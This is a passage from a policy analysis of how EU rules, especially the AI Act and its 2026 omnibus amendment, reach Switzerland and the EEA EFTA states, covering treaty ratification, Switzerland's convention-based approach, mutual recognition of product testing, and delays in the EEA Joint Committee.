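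This is correct about procedure but leaves out how such cases would usually go. Most disputes over product rules are about what an EU regulation means, since the chapters consist largely of EU regulations. In those cases the tribunal must ask the court, after which there may be little left to decide. The tribunal has more freedom to decide whether a compensatory measure is proportionate and, if the case involves no concepts of EU law, whether Switzerland may rely on an exception. A small country most needs an arbiter that does not belong to the other side when these two questions are decided.

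Without the package, a Swiss manufacturer that sells in Germany would still depend on the Court of Justice's reading of EU law, because German authorities follow it. Under the package, Switzerland could take part in the court's proceedings with the rights of a member state when the tribunal refers a question. Under the present agreement, its government can complain in the committee but cannot take the dispute any further.

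### Ratification so far

The EU and Switzerland signed the package on 2 March 2026. On the EU side, the European Parliament must still consent and the Council must then approve it, according to *EU–Switzerland relations* (2026) by MedTech Europe, the European trade association for medical technology. Until the package enters into force, the rules for medical devices stay as they are. Even then, the chapter on devices will need further technical work to be complete. The Council of the European Union's *Amending Protocol to the Agreement* (2026) already provides for Switzerland to have an observer's seat in the EU's medical device bodies, but the place of that provision in the chapter will not be settled until the technical work is done.

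The Swiss government divided the package into four bills. One updates the existing agreements, including the one on product testing. The other three cover new treaties on electricity, food safety and health, and the first bill could still take effect if voters rejected any of them.

The Council of States, the upper house of parliament, backed the package in principle in September 2026 by 29 votes to 15 (Swissinfo, *Swiss Senate gives clear backing to EU treaty package*, 2026). It then tightened the terms, according to Le News' *Switzerland’s upper house puts its stamp on the EU deal* (2026). People moving from the EU would have to submit information from their criminal record. The government could impose a levy on immigration if it caused serious problems. Anyone unemployed or on social assistance could not apply for the new permanent residence status. The government warned that a blanket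 exclusion of people on welfare would break the agreement on free movement, so Switzerland could face a case before the tribunal soon after the new rules take effect.

The upper house also wants a mandatory referendum, in which the package would need a majority of both voters and cantons. The government had proposed holding a referendum only if opponents collected enough signatures, with a simple majority of voters deciding it. The cantonal requirement may decide the outcome, because small rural cantons tend to be more sceptical of the EU. Appenzell Innerrhoden, with about 16,000 inhabitants, has half a cantonal vote, while Zurich, with about 1.6 million, has one.

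In November, two committees of the National Council, the lower house, disagreed over whether the EU treaties should need a double majority. The committee on political institutions voted 14 to 11 in favour, according to Südostschweiz's *Kommission verlangt Volks- und Ständemehr für die EU-Verträge* (2026). Two days later the foreign affairs committee, which leads on the package, voted 15 to 10 against. Südostschweiz's *Federführende Nationalratskommission gegen Ständemehr beim EU-Paket* (2026) reported that this committee also rejects immigration rules that would breach the treaties and wants parliament and the cantons to have more say whenever Switzerland takes over new EU law.

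On 7 December the lower house voted 120 to 70, with five abstentions, to debate the main bill in detail. The same day the upper house voted 21 to 19, with five abstentions, not to take up the electricity agreement (Hagen 2026, *Ständerat lehnt Stromabkommen mit EU ab*). The lower house can still take up the agreement, but a second refusal by the upper house would defeat it. The two houses still disagree over the referendum and immigration in the main bill, and a popular vote is likely to follow.

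### "Submission" or access

Südostschweiz's *Nationalrat will neue Verträge mit EU im Detail beraten* reported that the Swiss People's Party (SVP), the largest party in parliament, calls the package an "Unterwerfungsvertrag", a treaty of submission. The party objects that Switzerland would commit itself to laws it has not yet seen, made by institutions in which it has no vote. Voters could still say no, but they would know that the EU might punish them for it.

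The Swiss foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, argued on trade grounds, telling the upper house that Switzerland is among the world's 20 largest economies but that "to retain that strength, we need markets" (Swissinfo, *Swiss senators flex muscles over EU treaty package*). The medical technology industry wants the update for its own sector. In MedTech Europe's *European and Swiss medtech industry welcomes EU–Switzerland agreement package* (2026), the Swiss and European associations jointly welcomed "a more stable and predictable framework". The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, spoke of "strengthening legal certainty" (EUbusiness, *EU and Switzerland strengthen ties with package of agreements*).

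Switzerland already has some experience of voting under this kind of pressure. It could lose the whole Schengen agreement if it refused a Schengen rule, which is a harsher penalty than anything in the package. Opponents have twice forced a referendum on a Schengen rule in recent years. In 2019 almost 64% of voters accepted the EU's tighter gun law, and in 2022 more than 71% accepted a larger contribution to the EU's border agency. The SVP can fairly say that these were not free choices about guns or border guards. But the votes were real and the campaigns lively, and the gun law put to voters included an exception that lets Swiss soldiers keep their army rifles after they leave service.

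The strongest argument for the package is what happened to medical devices without it. In 2021 Switzerland kept its formal freedom to refuse the EU's rules, adopted them anyway, and lost recognition for its companies. The package would reduce that freedom, because a refusal would have consequences that a tribunal could enforce. In exchange, the EU would risk a ruling against it if it let a chapter lapse to gain leverage on another subject. This seems a good trade for a country that already copies most of the rules on its exports. It is a worse one in fields where the country wants to write its own rules. In those fields, the scope of each treaty matters more than the tribunal.

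## What Switzerland has decided about AI

AI is one of the fields in which Switzerland wants to write its own rules. On 12 February 2025 the Federal Council, the Swiss government, decided against a general AI law on the EU's model. It chose to ratify the AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the federal communications office (BAKOM), Switzerland will change its laws sector by sector where possible and make rules for all sectors only on matters central to fundamental rights, such as data protection. It will also use non-binding measures, such as industry standards and voluntary commitments.

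### The options the government compared

The government had ordered an analysis in November 2023 and asked for approaches compatible with both the AI Act and the convention. The result, BAKOM's *Auslegeordnung zur Regulierung von künstlicher Intelligenz* (2025), compared three approaches, each of which includes the one before it:

1. Carry on as before, with each federal office changing the laws in its own field when it sees a need.
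2. Ratify the convention as well, either with minimal measures that bind mainly public bodies or with fuller ones that put similar duties on companies.
3. Also pass a product law for AI that follows the AI Act, with matching risk categories and duties for providers and deployers.

BAKOM judged them by how well they would strengthen innovation, protect fundamental rights (including economic freedom) and raise public trust in AI. The first approach would leave companies the most freedom but produce gaps and contradictions. A bank and a health insurer, for example, could face different rules on explaining an automated refusal. Of the 66 federal offices that BAKOM surveyed, 41 replied, and most of those thought that rules for single sectors would not be enough.

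The third approach would have given Switzerland almost as many AI rules as an EU state. It would have put new duties on companies that only use AI and created new barriers to imports from countries without similar laws. BAKOM used the EU's 2021 estimate that compliance would cost up to 4–5% of investment in high-risk AI, and conformity assessments another 2–5%. The new costs would have fallen mainly on companies that sell only in Switzerland. BAKOM could not estimate how many AI products this would affect, because it had no reliable figures on the Swiss AI market and very few companies answered its questionnaire.

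The better argument against copying the act was that a Swiss version would not have made exports to the EU any easier unless the EU also extended the mutual recognition agreement to AI. BAKOM thought that unrealistic before the two sides had settled their wider negotiations. Switzerland had already matched the EU's rules on medical devices and still lost mutual recognition for them.

The Federal Council took the second approach. Its preference for sector rules and voluntary measures points towards the minimal version.

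### What the convention requires and leaves open

Switzerland had no part in passing the AI Act, but it chaired the talks on the convention, in which 57 states took part, including all G7 members. The chair, Thomas Schneider, was a senior official at BAKOM. BAKOM had therefore helped to create one of the options it compared. The Council of Europe adopted the text in May 2024, and the EU, Norway, Iceland, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the first to sign it that September.

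The convention requires states to make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It sets out principles such as transparency, accountability, equality and reliability. States must also give people legal remedies, have a framework for assessing the risks and effects of AI systems, and set up effective oversight.

Each state chooses the laws or other measures it uses to carry out the convention. The convention does not itself ban any use of AI, but states must consider whether bans or moratoriums are needed. It applies directly to public bodies. For companies, a state must address the risks from their use of AI in a way that fits the convention's purpose, and declare how it will do so. The convention does not cover defence or most research, and states may exclude national security.

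Swiss law already meets some of these requirements, such as the protection of democratic processes. It needs additions on transparency, on assessing effects on fundamental rights and on oversight, according to *Rechtliche Basisanalyse im Rahmen der Auslegeordnung zu den Regulierungsansätzen* (2024), a study by the federal justice office (Bundesamt für Justiz). One possible measure is a public register of the AI systems that authorities use. Companies and authorities must already tell people when a machine alone has made a decision about them, and parliament could also extend this duty to decisions that a machine has only partly made.

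### The convention beside the AI Act

**High-risk systems.** Unlike the AI Act, the convention has no list of high-risk uses. States are meant to match their measures to how severe and how likely the harm is. From December 2027, companies selling software in Munich that ranks job applicants will have to meet the act's high-risk requirements. For the same software in Zurich, the minimal version of the Swiss plan would require an impact assessment only from public bodies and a limited group of companies, which might or might not include private employers. Applicants in Zurich also have less general protection, because Swiss law only partly covers discrimination by private companies.

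The convention covers AI systems in general and has no separate rules for general-purpose models, so it puts none of the AI Act's specific duties on their makers. Switzerland's two federal technology institutes, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released an open language model called Apertus in September 2025. They designed it with the EU's transparency duties in mind, though no Swiss authority could have required them to. The government is also cautious about new international rules. In November 2026 it opposed a parliamentary motion calling for such rules on severe AI risks, though it partly shared the aim, as Anz reported in Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026). Geneva will host an international AI summit in June 2027.

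The convention leaves oversight to each state, sets no fines comparable to the AI Act's, and requires states to report on their progress to a conference of the parties. In the minimal version, existing Swiss bodies such as the financial regulator FINMA and the data protection commissioner could investigate breaches of the new AI rules but not issue orders or penalties.

Switzerland thereby avoids having to fit the AI Office's powers into its constitution, a problem Norway faces. But if the Commission ordered a dangerous model off the EU market, the convention would not give any Swiss authority the power to do the same in Switzerland. Norway and Iceland, which also signed the convention, expect to be bound by both it and the AI Act.

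### A law that is still years away

Federal Councillor Albert Rösti signed the convention in Strasbourg on 27 March 2025 (*Rechtliche Aspekte von KI*, a Bern University of Applied Sciences briefing). Officials were to prepare a bill for public consultation by the end of 2026 (Swiss Federal Chancellery, *Regulation of AI*). On 28 October 2026 the government published an interim report, and it now plans the consultation for spring 2027 (Swiss IT Magazine, *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung*, 2026). The bill will contain rules on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, oversight and risk assessment.

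After the consultation, the government has to revise the bill and send it to parliament, and opponents can then force a referendum, so binding rules look unlikely before 2029. By then, the EU's first bans will have applied for about four years.

The non-binding part is further along. BAKOM has published a survey of AI measures across the federal offices and a guide, with model clauses at three levels of detail, to help companies and associations write their own codes of conduct. The Swiss government's *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026) reports that people from business, universities and civil society broadly welcomed the combination of law and voluntary measures at a meeting in February 2026. This is the government's account of its own meeting, but the participants had a practical reason for their view, since voluntary codes can start while a law takes years. However, BAKOM concluded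 that self-regulation alone would probably not satisfy the convention.

Others think the plan is too weak. In 2024 the campaign group AlgorithmWatch led a broad coalition that called on the government to act against discrimination by AI. After the decision, a member of parliament asked whether the government was about to further weaken an already diluted approach. In its answer, summarised in datenrecht.ch's *Interpellation Marti (25.3199)*, the government ruled out adopting the AI Act directly and called specific bans premature. It left open product safety rules for AI, which could matter a lot to Swiss manufacturers.

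### AI built into products

The mutual recognition agreement does not cover the AI Act's requirements. In early 2025 BAKOM found that the act's high-risk rules would affect products with AI in a safety function in 12 of the agreement's 20 product sectors.

The omnibus has since changed the picture. Machinery has joined vehicles and tractors among the products for which the EU will write AI requirements into the product's own law. The 12 sectors now fall into two groups:

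| How the EU's AI requirements reach the product | Sectors of the Swiss agreement |
|---|---|
| Directly, through the AI Act | Lifts, pressure equipment, gas appliances, protective equipment, toys, medical devices, telecommunications equipment, equipment for explosive atmospheres, cableways |
| Through the law on the product itself | Machinery, vehicles, agricultural and forestry tractors |

A lift maker in Lucerne might use AI in its doors to detect a person in the way. Today a Swiss testing body can approve the lift for the EU. From 2 August 2028 the AI will also need an assessment by a body in the EU, and the company will have to appoint a representative there for the AI and put its importer's address on the packaging. A competitor in Milan can have one body check the lift and its AI together. The Swiss company may do the same and send all its testing to an EU body, in which case the Swiss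 body would lose a customer.

BAKOM expected this double assessment to apply from August 2027, but the omnibus has since postponed the high-risk rules. The omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so the Lucerne company can keep using its Swiss testing body if its AI only shortens waiting times.

To extend recognition to AI, Switzerland would need product rules equivalent to the AI Act in the sectors concerned. The EU would then have to consent to amending the agreement, which BAKOM thought possible only once the new package of treaties is in force, in 2028 at the earliest. Swiss testing bodies would also have to show that they can assess AI.

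The route is now simpler for machinery, at least in principle. Switzerland could copy the EU's AI requirements into its machinery rules without passing an AI law, and its mutual recognition agreement with the EU already has a machinery chapter. But the EU would first have to agree to update that chapter for its new machinery regulation. The Commission could open the same route for other products by using its new power to limit the AI Act's requirements for them.

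### Was it the right choice?

Swiss business largely supports the government's decision. The business federation economiesuisse welcomed it on the day it was announced, in *Gute Nachricht aus dem Bundesrat* (2025). In *KI in der Schweiz* (2026), the federation again rejected a law on the EU's model and asked for a few flexible changes to existing laws. BAKOM found less agreement among companies than this suggests. Most of those it heard from were critical of adopting the whole act, and many wanted to see first how EU states applied it. Some also asked the government to avoid a "Swiss finish", meaning Swiss rules that differ from the EU's or go further. According to *Swiss AI Regulation*, a note by the Zurich law firm Homburger, the government also aims to avoid this.

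Waiting has had some advantages. A Swiss copy of the EU's 2024 AI Act would already need rewriting. Much of Swiss law is also general enough to cover AI without new statutes. If software injures someone, courts can apply the ordinary liability rules. Owners of self-driving cars are liable for damage the cars cause and must carry insurance.

The decision has little effect on software exporters, because a Swiss copy of the act would not have changed their duties in the EU. It most disadvantages people in Switzerland whom AI systems judge, such as job applicants and borrowers, because they will have few rights specific to AI for several years. It will also disadvantage manufacturers of products with AI in a safety function, who will face the second assessment from August 2028.

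The loss to manufacturers was hard to avoid in February 2025, when the EU was refusing to update the agreement. If Switzerland ratifies the package, the lack of Swiss AI safety rules for products could become the main obstacle, and the bill planned for spring 2027 does not appear to include them. The government could prepare a narrow set of these rules for lifts, toys and the other sectors in the first row of the table, without copying the act's rules on hiring or credit. This would be the third of the four levels of alignment described earlier, recognition for AI in products. economiesuisse could probably accept it, since it wants a working agreement on product testing and opposes a general AI law. If the government waits for the package to enter into force before drafting the rules, Swiss manufacturers will probably face the double assessment for at least a year or two.

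## Keeping up when the rules change

Switzerland has chosen to do without the EU's AI rules for now. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein intend to adopt them but, like Switzerland, have none in force yet. On 12 November 2026, 28 months after the EU published the AI Act, Norway's digitalisation ministry confirmed in a memo on Europalov that the act was still outside the EEA Agreement. By then the act's first bans had applied in the EU for 21 months and its rules on general-purpose models for 15.

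### How long EU acts wait

Twice a year the EEA Joint Committee reports how many acts already apply in the EU but have not been added to the EEA Agreement. The backlog grew from 561 acts in October 2024 to 610 the following April, according to the Council of the EU. The Joint Committee reported 615 on 1 October 2025 and 595 on 8 April 2026. Of the 595, 214 had applied in the EU for less than six months, and the other 381 were clearly late. The Commission's count is a little higher. In November 2025 Commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis told ministers from both sides that the backlog was 638 acts, including 53 from before 2021, according to the minutes of the EEA Council (2026).

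These figures allow a rough estimate of the average wait. Between May 2025 and May 2026 the committee took in about 640 acts, while about 600 were waiting at any one time. In a queue of steady length, the average wait is the number waiting divided by the number served per year, which here comes to about eleven months. Individual acts vary a great deal:

| EU act | Began to apply in the EU | Entered the EEA Agreement | Wait |
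|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | May 2018 | July 2018 | 6 weeks |
| Regulation on European Green Bonds | December 2024 | October 2025 | 10 months |
| Data Governance Act | September 2023 | December 2025 | 2 years 2 months |
| Temporary rules on detecting child abuse material | August 2021 | December 2025 | 4 years 4 months |
| Regulation on business statistics | January 2021 | March 2026 | 5 years 2 months |
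| AI Act, first bans | February 2025 | Not by November 2026 | 21 months so far |

The rules on child abuse material entered the agreement about four months before they were due to lapse. The EEA Joint Committee (2026) added the regulation on business statistics more than six years after its adoption, although this is not a particularly sensitive subject. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, has applied in full since February 2024, but the committee's reports of November 2025 and May 2026 do not list it among the important acts added to the agreement.

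The GDPR entered the EEA Agreement quickly partly because Norway had prepared for it early and partly because national authorities enforce it. The AI Act gives an EU body power over companies, and similar provisions have also slowed financial and energy acts. Enforcement can't be the whole explanation, because the Data Governance Act waited more than two years even though national authorities enforce it. Some acts probably wait because no ministry is in a hurry. A June 2026 briefing for the Norwegian parliament's European committee described most of the disputed files as "gjengangere", or repeat items from the previous meeting (Stortinget, 2026).

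Delay also holds back changes that ease the rules for companies. Since 1 January 2026, EU rules on financial benchmarks, such as the reference interest rates in loan contracts, have been lighter for providers of smaller benchmarks. In July the Norwegian government listed the lighter rules as ready for the EEA Agreement, subject to parliament's consent because they require a change in the law. Until the law changes, Norwegian providers of smaller benchmarks still have duties that no longer apply in Sweden.

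### The omnibus as a moving target

The AI omnibus was a change of this kind on a larger scale. Besides the late standards and slow preparations in the member states, the EU cited consultations that had shown a need to make compliance easier and clearer without lowering the level of protection, according to the preamble published by the Council of the EU. *AI-omnibus*, a briefing by the Danish business federation Dansk Industri, explains that the postponement was meant to ensure standards and guidance were in place before companies had to follow the rules.

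The omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk rules would have applied. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit by sixteen months and those for AI in regulated products by twelve. Member states got another year to open their regulatory sandboxes, and companies with image and text generators already on the market got four more months to add machine-readable marks. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the omnibus was the first substantive amendment of the act, and companies would be wrong to treat it as a general pause.

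Norwegian organisations had commented on the draft AI law by 30 September 2025. Seven weeks later the Commission proposed the omnibus, and some of what they had commented on was out of date. The ministry opened its second consultation on 30 October 2026. Teige reported that the consultation paper, much like the EU, attributes the EU's postponement to delays in technical standards, guidance and national supervision. The minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, presented the changes as simpler requirements and more chances for companies to test new products. Norwegian consultations normally last three months, which would take this one to the end of January and leave little time to finish a bill for the spring.

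The text may change again before parliament votes. The Commission has also proposed revising the EU's laws on medical devices and diagnostic tests. Part of that proposal would move both products to the section of the AI Act's Annex I that already covers cars and aircraft. AI in these products would then face far fewer requirements under the act, according to *Proposed amendments to the AI Act*, a notice from KAN, the German commission on occupational safety and standards. If the EU adopts this in 2027, Norway will have to adjust its law again, possibly within months of passing it.

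The EU has asked the three states not to wait for it to finish changing its rules, understandable as that would be. At the EEA Council on 20 November 2025, a day after the Commission proposed the omnibus, the EU's diplomatic service told them to put more effort into incorporating legislation and warned against a "wait-and-see" approach to laws that the EU was about to simplify. The warning was about simplification in general, but Norway took roughly this approach with its AI bill. In autumn 2026 a Commission official responsible for relations with the EEA again told the three states to do more to respect the agreement, according to Euractiv's *Les pays de l'EEE dans le collimateur de Bruxelles pour leur retard*. A few weeks earlier, Icelandic voters had rejected a return to EU membership talks, so Iceland is likely to depend on the EEA Agreement for some time.

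### How each kind of rule reaches Norway

Six kinds of rule make up the EU's AI law, and they reach an outside country by different routes.

| Kind of rule | Route into the EEA | What Norway does |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation, such as the AI Act or the omnibus | Joint Committee decision | Passes a statute, with parliament's consent to the decision |
| Delegated act | Its own Joint Committee decision | Usually issues a ministerial regulation |
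| Implementing act | Its own Joint Committee decision | Usually issues a ministerial regulation |
| Guidelines | No binding route | Authorities may follow them or write their own |
| Code of practice | No binding route | Nothing, and companies may follow the code if they wish |
| Harmonised standard | Through the European standards organisations | The national standards body publishes it as a Norwegian standard |

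The Commission's regulation on how it evaluates general-purpose models shows what happens to an implementing act. The Commission published a draft on 12 March 2026, took comments for four weeks and adopted the final text on 20 July. It was in force in the EU three weeks later. In Norway, the government's special committee on communications handles the regulation. The ministry had accepted it by 12 November, which is quick by EEA standards, but it has to wait for the AI Act, as does every delegated or implementing act that the Commission adopts in the meantime.

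The Commission's guidelines have effect in Norway only if people choose to follow them. The annexes to the EEA Agreement have a heading for non-binding acts that the parties should "take note" of, but this obliges nobody to follow them. Nkom, the communications authority, will probably rely on the Commission's guidelines and publish its own in Norwegian. TEK Norge asked that any national guidance only clarify the EU's criteria, so that companies would not have to read two sets. That is sensible, but someone at Nkom would have to notice when the Commission revises a guideline and update the Norwegian version, without any treaty procedure to prompt them.

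A code of practice is easier to keep up with, because a company in Trondheim can already follow the EU's code on labelling AI content. But it gets no legal benefit at home from doing so, since Norwegian authorities don't yet have an AI law to judge the company's conduct by.

Standards arrive fastest, because Standard Norge, the national standards body, belongs to the European organisations that write them and must publish each finished European standard as a Norwegian one. An engineer in Oslo can therefore work to the standard on AI risk management as soon as one in Copenhagen can. *Roper varsko om viktig høring* (Røise, 2026) reported that in June 2026 Standard Norge was urging Norwegian companies to comment on draft AI standards, but that the technology sector had responded little. The legal effect is again the weak point, because the presumption of compliance comes from the AI Act. Nav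 warned the ministry that the legal weight of AI standards in Norwegian law could be unclear.

The rules therefore arrive in order from least to most binding. A Norwegian company can learn in detail how to comply with a law that does not yet bind it at home, while a competitor can ignore all of it.

### A change to the threshold, with dates

Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold for systemic risk by delegated act when changes in the technology make it necessary, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The threshold is now 10^25 operations used in training. The Commission might raise it if ordinary models pass it, or lower it if better training methods make smaller models just as capable.

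Suppose the Commission lowers the threshold to 10^24 in a delegated act adopted on 1 March 2027, and the AI Act has entered the EEA Agreement by then, which is an optimistic assumption. The European Parliament and the Council have until 1 June to object. If neither does, the act is published in June and applies in the EU from early July. If either asks for three more months, it applies from October instead. Officials in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein then assess the act, agree on a draft decision with the Commission and submit the draft to the Joint Committee. With an average wait of eleven months after the July date, the new threshold would apply in Norway in June 2028.

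Even a small change can realistically take eleven months to enter the EEA Agreement. The EEA Joint Committee (2026) took that long to add a regulation adopted in October 2024 that amended three older ones, two of them on tractors and motorcycles.

For example, the provider of a model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations and sold in both Gothenburg and Bergen has to meet the duties for models with systemic risk from July 2027 because of the EU market. Norwegian users get most of the benefit, since the provider is unlikely to keep a second, untested version for Norway. The delay would usually make no difference to them.

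The delay would matter if the provider ignored its new duties and the Commission ordered the model off the market. To extend that order to Norway, either the EFTA Surveillance Authority or Nkom would need the provider to have broken a rule that also applied there. Until June 2028 the provider would have broken none, so neither authority would have legal grounds to copy the order. Effective supervision therefore depends on adopting rule changes promptly.

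The Commission can also use criteria listed in the act to designate an individual model as posing systemic risk, even if the model is below the threshold. Because such a decision concerns one company and involves no new legislation, it could reach Norway through the supervisory arrangement within weeks. The negotiators should make sure the adaptation text covers designations as well as fines and withdrawals.

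If the AI Act is still outside the agreement in 2027, the new threshold will have to wait until the act is added. A country that has copied the act into its own statute keeps the old threshold until its parliament amends the law.

### The pace of the technology

An eleven-month wait matters more in a field that changes quickly. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled human would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months on its mostly software-related tasks. At that rate, they grow about eightfold in eleven months. The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours. If the trend continued, a rule that took effect in the EU when the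 longest time horizon was 27 hours would take effect in Norway when it was about 220 hours, or more than five working weeks.

An eleven-month delay used to span fewer doublings of the time horizon, because growth was slower. METR estimated in March 2025 that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months over the preceding six years, a pace at which eleven months covers fewer than two doublings. Applying the latest rate to all 28 months since the AI Act was published would wrongly give nearly eight doublings. In the 20 months since March 2025, the time horizon has grown from about an hour to 27 hours, which is nearly five doublings, and METR's tasks have become harder in that time.

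Much of the AI Act does not go out of date this quickly. A ban on reading employees' emotions and a duty to label deepfakes make as much sense for a model that can work for five weeks as for one that can work for an hour. The parts that age are tied to what models can do: the computing threshold, the list of high-risk uses, the standards and the code of practice for the largest models. The Commission can change the threshold and the list without a new regulation, which is sensible, but in the EEA each such change goes through the same committee as a whole regulation.

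The EU is also slow, taking more than three years to adopt the AI Act after the Commission proposed it in April 2021. The three EEA EFTA states then add their own delay.

### Has the delay done any harm?

The better of two arguments that the delay has done little harm is that it spared Norway a false start. If Norway had kept to its plan to have a law in force by late summer 2026, its parliament would have passed high-risk rules in the spring and then had to postpone them almost at once, while companies such as Talvik paid for preparations on the old timetable. The EU itself came within six days of that outcome.

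The argument applies only to the high-risk rules, though. The omnibus left the first eight bans in place and barely changed the labelling duties for deepfakes. The Commission proposed the omnibus in November 2025, nine months after the bans began to apply, so it can't explain why Norway had no bans by then. Norway also avoided the false start mostly by luck, since nobody in Oslo knew in 2024 that the EU would change the rules.

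The omnibus supports the other argument, that EU states were late too, but lateness has different consequences inside the EU because the AI Act applies directly in every member state. An employee in Malmö could rely on the ban on emotion recognition in court even if Sweden had been slow to name an authority, while an employee in Oslo has no such rule to cite, however prepared Nkom is. California has also banned the practice, as Funderud reported in October, so Norwegian workers lack a protection that some American workers have.

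Karianne Tung, then the minister, told NTB in August that existing laws still cover AI. That is a fair reply on emotion recognition. An employer who scans employees' faces is processing personal data and would struggle to justify it under the GDPR, because employees are rarely free to refuse. However, Norway has no general duty to label deepfakes of politicians, and an election campaign would be a bad time to be without one.

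The harm looks modest so far, but it would grow quickly if Norway still had no AI law in December 2027. Talvik's customers in Denmark will then have to use a hiring tool with logs and human oversight, while their Norwegian competitors would not.

### Ways to shorten the wait

Norway and the EU could apply new rules provisionally from the day of the Joint Committee's decision, before any parliament has approved it. Article 103 of the EEA Agreement already allows something similar after six months. Provisional application would help with decisions that are stuck in a parliament, but not with the AI Act, on which the Joint Committee has not yet decided. It also fits badly with Norwegian and Icelandic law, because companies there have no duties under new EEA rules until national law imposes them. If Norway promised the EU that it would apply a new ban, no authority could fine an employer for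 ignoring it until a national rule imposed it. To enforce the ban, the government would have to impose duties before parliament had agreed to them, but the Norwegian constitution requires a basis in law for any such interference with individuals. In Liechtenstein, incorporated regulations apply directly, so provisional application would work at once but would also deprive parliament of more of its say.

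**Automatic updating** would go further. The treaty could provide that later amendments to an EU act already in the agreement apply without a new decision. The Windsor Framework, part of the UK's withdrawal agreement with the EU, does this for goods in Northern Ireland, where the listed EU acts apply as the EU amends or replaces them. The two sides must still agree to add a new act, as they did on 10 November 2026 in the Cabinet Office's *Decision No 3/2026 of the Joint Committee* (2026). To compensate for the loss of control, 30 of the 90 members of Northern Ireland's assembly can ask the UK government to block an amendment that would significantly affect everyday life there.

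With automatic updating, the omnibus amending the AI Act would have reached Norway on 27 July 2026, including the postponement and the new ban on sexual deepfakes. But the EU's legislature would then make Norwegian law directly, and section 115 of Norway's constitution does not let parliament transfer such power to the EU while Norway is outside it. Parliament could perhaps accept automatic updating for small technical changes, such as changes to the threshold, on the ground that it is only slightly intrusive, but hardly for new bans or higher fines. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein would also lose their right to refuse amendments, which is their main protection under the EEA Agreement.

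A country can get a similar result on its own by writing into its statute that the AI Act applies "as amended from time to time". If the statute refers to the act as it stands in the EEA Agreement, updates still wait for the Joint Committee's decision, and the country skips only the step after it. If it refers to the act as it stands in the EU, updates take effect at once. Parliament can repeal the reference at any time, so it gives up less than it would by treaty. But companies in Norway, for example, could be fined under a text that parliament had never discussed and that might not yet exist in Norwegian. It's also far from settled that the Norwegian constitution lets parliament delegate lawmaking to a foreign legislature in this way, even revocably.

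Automatically following EU amendments can also put an EEA state in technical breach of the EEA agreement, because the state is bound by the old text until the Joint Committee adopts the change. If the high-risk rules had been in the agreement in July 2026, a Norwegian statute that automatically followed the EU's postponement would have caused such a breach, even though Norway would have been applying the same rules as the EU. The Surveillance Authority would be unlikely to sue, but a government should not design a law that depends on this.

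The last option is for parliament to give a ministry **wide powers to make regulations**. Norway's draft AI law grants some of these powers, and Nav supported it. Ministers could then write an amended threshold or a postponed date into Norwegian law within days of the Joint Committee's decision, or even before it. Such powers are common in Norway and raise the fewest constitutional doubts. However, they move decisions from parliament to the government, and a minister who dislikes an amendment can quietly leave the old rule in place. They also don't shorten the negotiations with the EU.

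Parliament could limit that power by subject. It could let the ministry adopt EU changes that postpone a rule, relieve companies of a duty or alter a technical value, and keep for itself any new ban, higher fine or new power to enter premises. The ministry could then have adopted most of the omnibus alone, while the ban on sexual deepfakes would have gone to parliament and presumably passed quickly. Parliament would also need to know earlier what was coming. A working group of Stortinget has proposed that the government regularly tell the European committee what stage each important EU act has reached and what position the government is taking on it, so that members can follow an act and object before it enters the agreement.

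None of these powers would have brought the AI Act itself into the EEA, because Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein first have to agree with the EU on who supervises the makers of general-purpose models. The Joint Committee could avoid this problem by incorporating the act in two parts. The bans, the transparency duties and the high-risk rules that national authorities enforce could come first, because they need little adaptation. The AI Office's powers could follow once the negotiators have settled them. The EU would be better off than it is now, when companies in Norway are under none of the act's rules at home, though it may object that the three states would get the single market in AI before the supervision that goes with it.

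## Influencing the rules without a vote

Faster incorporation would bring EU rules to Norway sooner but would not change their content. Once the EU has adopted a regulation, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein can negotiate only the adaptation text. If they want a different rule, they have to persuade the people who write it. The EEA Agreement gives them some rights to try. Officials call this decision-shaping because it does not include a vote.

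### Before the Commission makes a proposal

Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway have the best chance of influencing a rule while the Commission is still drafting it. Article 99 of the EEA Agreement requires the Commission to informally ask their experts for advice in the same way as it asks experts from EU states. When the Commission sends a finished proposal to the Council, it must also send the three states a copy, and either side can ask to discuss it in the Joint Committee.

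Norway took part in the EU's early work on AI. In April 2018, it and 24 EU states signed a declaration on cooperation in AI. Ieva Martinkenaite of the Norwegian telecoms company Telenor was one of the 52 members of the expert group whose ethics guidelines influenced the AI Act. The Commission chose the members, so she did not speak for the Norwegian government.

The three states can also send the EU a joint position paper, which EFTA calls an EEA EFTA Comment. Some are broad, such as the Standing Committee of the EFTA States' *30 Years, 30 States* (2024), on Europe's competitiveness. Others deal with a single subject, such as the EEA EFTA States' *EEA EFTA Comment on Artificial Intelligence and Data Strategy* (2020), which appeared ten months before the Commission proposed the AI Act. In it, the three states supported a risk-based approach to any new AI rules and agreed with the Commission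 that existing law already covered many of the problems.

The AI Act takes a risk-based approach, but Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway cannot claim credit for it, because the Commission had already suggested it in its February 2020 white paper. The three states also asked the Commission to include them in all its future work on the European data economy. Such requests are common. When the three states welcomed the EU's proposed Industrial Accelerator Act in 2026, they also stressed the integrity of the EEA Agreement. They have to use part of their influence to secure their inclusion, which a member state can take for granted.

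The ministry's memo on europalov.no mentions the national position that Norway sent during the 2021 consultation on the AI Act, but not what Norway asked for.

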